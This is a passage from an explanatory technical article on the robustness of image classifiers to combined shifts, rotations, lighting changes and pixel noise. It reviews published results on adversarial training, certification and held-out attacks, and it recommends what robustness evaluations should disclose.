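| Digits | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| Small colour photographs | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

Of the digits, 10.20% fail the shift test and 29.02% fail the rotation test, so at least 60.78% pass both. Only 26.02% pass the combined test, so at least 34.76% are robust to every shift alone and every rotation alone in the grid but fail on some combination of the two.

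The effect is smaller on ImageNet. At most 44.98% of the photographs pass both single tests, so at most 14% can pass both and still fail the combined test. Because the size of the effect varies so much, a tester can't estimate it by applying a standard reduction to the single-test scores.

Training can remove most of a weakness that the developers know about. When Engstrom and colleagues added randomly rotated and shifted digits to the training data, accuracy under both changes rose from 26.02% to 95.79%.

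### Does training against pixel noise help?

Developers often harden a network with adversarial training, which means training it on the worst altered pictures that a search can find. The alterations are usually pixel noise whose size is limited by a pixel norm. This training does not necessarily prepare the network for movement.

Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network to resist small pixel changes made it much worse at recognising shifted digits. Its accuracy under shifts was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for an ordinary network. The two networks were nearly equal under rotations, but the hardened one scored only 1.20% when shifts and rotations were combined. On small colour photographs, hardening lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points under shifts and 4 under rotations, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 12 points. The team concluded that the two kinds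 of robustness are largely independent, which fits the photograph results better than the digit results.

Durand and colleagues reported in 2026 that even hardened networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion, but their only evidence is that the networks lacked certificates of robustness to it.

Noise training isn't always harmful. In the DeepG experiments, adding it to training on shifted digits slightly improved robustness to shifts, so the harm seems to come from training only for noise.

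### How one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the two can conflict, using an artificial task. Each picture has the label +1 or −1, one strong pixel and many faint ones. With 10,000 faint pixels, suitable numbers are:

- The strong pixel's value is the label plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1/3.
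- Each faint pixel's value is 0.03 times the label plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong pixel is right 99.9% of the time. Noise of 0.06 per pixel hardly affects it. But if the picture shifts slightly, a faint pixel takes the strong pixel's place, and the classifier is then right only 51% of the time.

Another classifier could add up all the faint pixels. Their sum averages about +300 or −300, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is also right 99.9% of the time. Shifting the picture barely changes the sum, but noise of 0.06 on every pixel can change it by 600, from about +300 to about −300, which flips the predicted label.

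By the theorem, no classifier can have a low worst-case error rate under both kinds of change. The average of its worst-case error rates under the two is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of places the strong pixel can move to. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of one half.

Real photographs have many more clues than this, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that their task is much simpler than classifying real data. The theorem shows how a conflict can arise but doesn't prove that one is unavoidable for stop signs.

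### Training for two kinds of change

The same paper measured the conflict on real pictures. For each training picture, the team searched for the worst pixel noise and the worst rotation and shift, then trained on whichever gave the higher loss. The table compares these networks with networks trained on only one kind of change.

| Training | Digits, noise | Digits, rotation and shift | Digits, worse of the two | Photographs, worse of the two |
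|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift only | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

Training for both is clearly worthwhile, though it lowers the score on each single test by a few percentage points. Running the two specialised networks side by side would not be a good substitute. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one change, may be robust to neither, because when they disagree, nothing indicates which one to trust.

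The 83.8% accuracy still applies only to an attacker who picks one kind of change per picture, so Tramèr and Boneh also tried mixtures. The shares of each permitted limit added up to 100%, such as half the permitted noise with half the permitted rotation and shift. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs.

These mixtures are milder than the corner of the yaw-and-dimming table. They correspond to its diagonal, from full yaw with no dimming to full dimming with no yaw, where the margin is still 0.2. If a network's margin fell linearly, as it does in the table, mixing would produce no new errors. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise comes close to this, lowering accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The linear argument fails for rotation because rotation moves a picture's contents along curves. Allowing both changes at full strength could only lower the scores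 further.

### Attacks kept back for the test

Developers can't train a network for every change, so it is also useful to test how well it handles changes it wasn't trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed six attacks for use only in testing. They include elastic warping, which pulls parts of the picture in different directions, and patterns resembling fog and snow.

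A network's score for each attack is its total accuracy over six attack strengths, expressed as a percentage of the best total achieved by training specifically against that attack. The last column below gives the average score over the six held-out attacks, for networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories.

| Pixel noise in training, of 255 steps | Ordinary accuracy | Pixel-noise score | Held-out score |
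|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too pessimistic for moderate training, which tripled the held-out score while lowering ordinary accuracy by three percentage points. The later rows are more worrying, because between 4 and 16 steps the pixel-noise score rises by 17 points while the held-out score falls by 5. A developer who watched only the pixel-noise score would choose 16 steps and get a network that is worse at nearly everything else.

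Warping is the held-out attack most like a change of viewpoint, because it moves parts of the picture instead of recolouring them. In a related study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on strong warps. This generally improved accuracy against strong warps but reduced it against all four of the study's other types of attack.

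The range of distortion strengths tested also matters. One network trained on pixel noise seemed to handle small warps well but failed on large ones. Testing only small warps would have suggested that robustness to pixel noise carries over to warping.

These experiments used networks from the 2010s, but newer ones can show the same pattern. EVA-CLIP, for example, was much more robust to the search over soft spots of light than to the one over coloured triangles.

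### Pictures from unusual viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V+, including some hardened against pixel noise and some trained on pictures heavily altered by methods called AugMix and DeepAugment. Earlier studies had found such models more robust to noise or image corruption, but the ones tested here did poorly on unusual viewpoints.

This is good evidence that the hardening doesn't solve the viewpoint problem, but because every model did poorly, it is weaker evidence that the hardening makes the problem worse.

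Training on unusual viewpoints works much better, but the benefit depends on how closely the test images resemble the training images. The table gives the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 before and after viewpoint training.

| Test pictures | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, same search as in training | 8.98% | 59.61% | 50.6 |
| ImageNet-V, from an earlier search | 28.15% | 38.96% | 10.8 |
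| MIRO, objects seen from many sides | 57.41% | 65.86% | 8.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 37.39% | 1.5 |
| CO3D, objects seen from many sides | 64.68% | 66.04% | 1.4 |
| OOWL, objects seen from many sides | 51.41% | 52.13% | 0.7 |

All of these tests involve viewpoint, yet the gain ranges from less than one point to 50.6. Part of this difference is expected, since ordinary collections contain few of the worst views. But the network gained 1.5 points on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, so the ObjectNet gain may have little to do with viewpoint.

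Someone who saw only the first row, where the search and rendering style match those used in training, would greatly overestimate the benefit for a camera on a street.

### Adding a shift to a lighting certificate

Certificates for combined changes exist, but they can be much harder to obtain. Korzh and colleagues certified smoothed ImageNet classifiers against several combinations, including some that involve contrast and brightness.

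| Changes | Ranges | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | c 0.6 to 1.4, b ±0.4 | 62% |
| Brightness and shift | b ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% |
| Contrast and shift | c 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 9% |
| Contrast, brightness and shift | c 0.8 to 1.2, b ±0.2, ±15 pixels | 6% |
| Contrast, brightness, shift and blur | c 0.95 to 1.05, b ±0.1, ±3 pixels, blur 1 to 3 | 20% |

Adding a shift to contrast and brightness changes lowers certified accuracy from 62% to 6%, even though the contrast and brightness ranges are half as wide. This drop does not necessarily mean that the classifier handles the lighting changes on 56% of the photographs but fails on them once the picture also moves.

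The figures don't support that reading, because each row describes a different network, trained for that row's combination of changes. The certificate also requires the right label to win more than half of the vote over randomly altered copies of the image. Korzh and colleagues explain that for some combinations of contrast and shift, the random changes even out the vote among labels too much, so the right label often misses this threshold and the certified figure is too low.

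Surprisingly, certified accuracy is still 46% for brightness combined with a much larger shift, so shifting the picture is probably not the main problem. The difficulty appears when contrast and shift occur together, and it may lie more in the smoothing method than in the networks. A search for errors over the same ranges would help settle this, but the comparison lists only certified accuracy.

The cause may not matter much to a buyer, because this method gives a certificate for all three changes on only 30 of the 500 test photographs.

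### The order of the changes

Applying the same changes to a picture in a different order can give a different result. For example, brightening a pixel with the value 0.8 by 0.3 gives 1.1, which the software clips to 1, and multiplying by a contrast factor of 0.7 then gives 0.7. If the contrast change comes first, the pixel goes to 0.56 and then to 0.86.

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) built an attack that combines pixel noise with changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. It searches for the best order in which to apply these six changes as well as the strength of each. The attack doesn't try all 720 possible orders. It starts with a weighted blend of them, adjusts the weights to raise the classifier's loss, and then settles on one order. Compared with random orders, this raised the attack's success rate by an average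 of 9% on small colour photographs and 7% on ImageNet.

With a physical camera, lighting and camera pose take effect before the sensor records anything, and sensor noise and processing come afterwards. A search over all orders of these changes can therefore find errors on images that no camera would produce. For a claim about a particular camera, it makes more sense to apply the changes in the order they occur with that camera.

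Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on these combined attacks. These networks were more accurate than networks hardened in other ways, by an average of 30–60% under combinations of colour changes and rotation, and by 15–22% when the attack used all the changes. The team describes them as robust to any combination of the tested attacks, but that claim covers only the six changes used in training, which do not include a moving shadow or a camera that turns to the side.

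### A search that works for one family and fails for another

The standard way to find harmful pixel noise is to follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Engstrom and colleagues found that this works badly for rotations and shifts. On small colour photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy was:

- 62.69% under a gradient search with 200 steps
- 20.13% under the worst of ten random tries
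- 2.80% under the full grid

Gradient search, when carried over from tests of pixel noise, can overestimate a classifier's robustness to rotations and shifts. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and the shift vary, and the search stops at the nearest one. An ImageNet network trained on rotated and shifted pictures had an accuracy of 65.96% on unaltered photographs and 66.05% under gradient search, but about half that, 32.90%, under a grid search over angles and shifts.

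The same problem may affect Hsiung and colleagues' results, because their attack also adjusts the rotation angle by gradient steps. Testing a grid of angles, combined with their search over the other changes, would show whether their networks are as robust to rotation as they appear.

Random tests can mislead in a similar way. Training that ImageNet network on random rotations and shifts raised its accuracy on randomly altered pictures from 63.39% to 68.60%, but raised its accuracy under the grid only from 31.42% to 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture raised accuracy under the grid to 52.76%.

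Even for pixel noise, a search for errors can fail when the kind of noise changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit network against three kinds of noise at once. Gradient searches suggested that it resisted all three, but attacks that don't use the gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to ignore pixel changes below a certain size, so the gradient was zero even though larger changes to a few pixels still caused errors. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a follow-up study, therefore stresses restarting each search many times and using a broad set of attacks.

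### Is a certificate for pixel noise still worth having?

Researchers disagree about how much effort a single family of changes deserves, and most of the effort so far has gone to pixel noise. Mangal, Leino and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *Is certifying ℓp robustness still worthwhile?*, where "ℓp robustness" means robustness to pixel changes with a bounded ℓp norm. Dai, Xiang and colleagues titled their 2024 position paper *Beyond robustness against single attack types*.

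There is a reasonable case for these certificates. Every camera produces some noise, so a classifier that changes its answer when each pixel's brightness shifts by one or two levels is poorly suited to any safety-critical use. A certificate also stays valid if someone invents a better attack within the same ball.

Pixel-norm proofs also help with other kinds of change, because a proof about camera movement can use a small pixel-norm ball to allow for rendering error. In the DeepG experiments, training with noise also made networks easier to certify against shifts.

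The case against norm-ball defenses is that camera turns and shadows usually fall outside the balls, and an attacker is free to choose such a change. Training for larger balls can also reduce performance. Kang and colleagues found that the strongest noise training reduced ordinary accuracy from 86.7% to 70.8% and gave a lower held-out score than moderate training.

A small amount of noise robustness is a sensible minimum, but even a large amount is a poor substitute for testing other changes. A certificate that covers only noise does not justify calling a classifier "robust", and neither does one that covers only yaw or only brightness.

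### What an evaluation should disclose

A reader can judge how far a robustness score extends only if the evaluation describes the test in enough detail. For a stop-sign classifier tested in a rendered scene, the description might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Families tested | Yaw, and the strength of one lamp |
| Ranges | Yaw from −5° to 5°, lamp from 50% to 100% |
| Combinations | Every yaw with every lamp strength; pitch, roll and position fixed |
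| Search effort | A grid of 0.1° and 2% steps, or 2,626 renderings per sign |
| Changes used in training | Random yaw up to 10°, no lighting changes |
| Held-out family | Fog, tested once on the final network |

Combinations need the most careful description, because "tested for yaw and lighting" could mean that yaw and lighting were varied one at a time or together in every combination. Varying them one at a time takes only 126 renderings on this grid, so the smaller test is tempting. Listing what stayed fixed is just as important, since a reader may otherwise assume that the test included pitch.

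Reports should give separate scores for each family of changes and each combination of families. The digit network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on noise scores 91.4% on noise and 0.2% on movement, but its average of 45.8% makes it seem mediocre but usable.

Reporting accuracy at several range limits also helps, because accuracy can fall steeply just beyond a single limit. An evaluation that searches for errors should state the search method, the number of tries and restarts, and whether a different kind of search found more errors.

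Only the held-out family provides evidence about changes the developers didn't prepare for, and it covers just one such change. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise against training on the attacks in their test. Choosing between networks by their fog scores would also spoil the test. If the developers change the network after seeing the fog result, they need a new held-out family for the next test.
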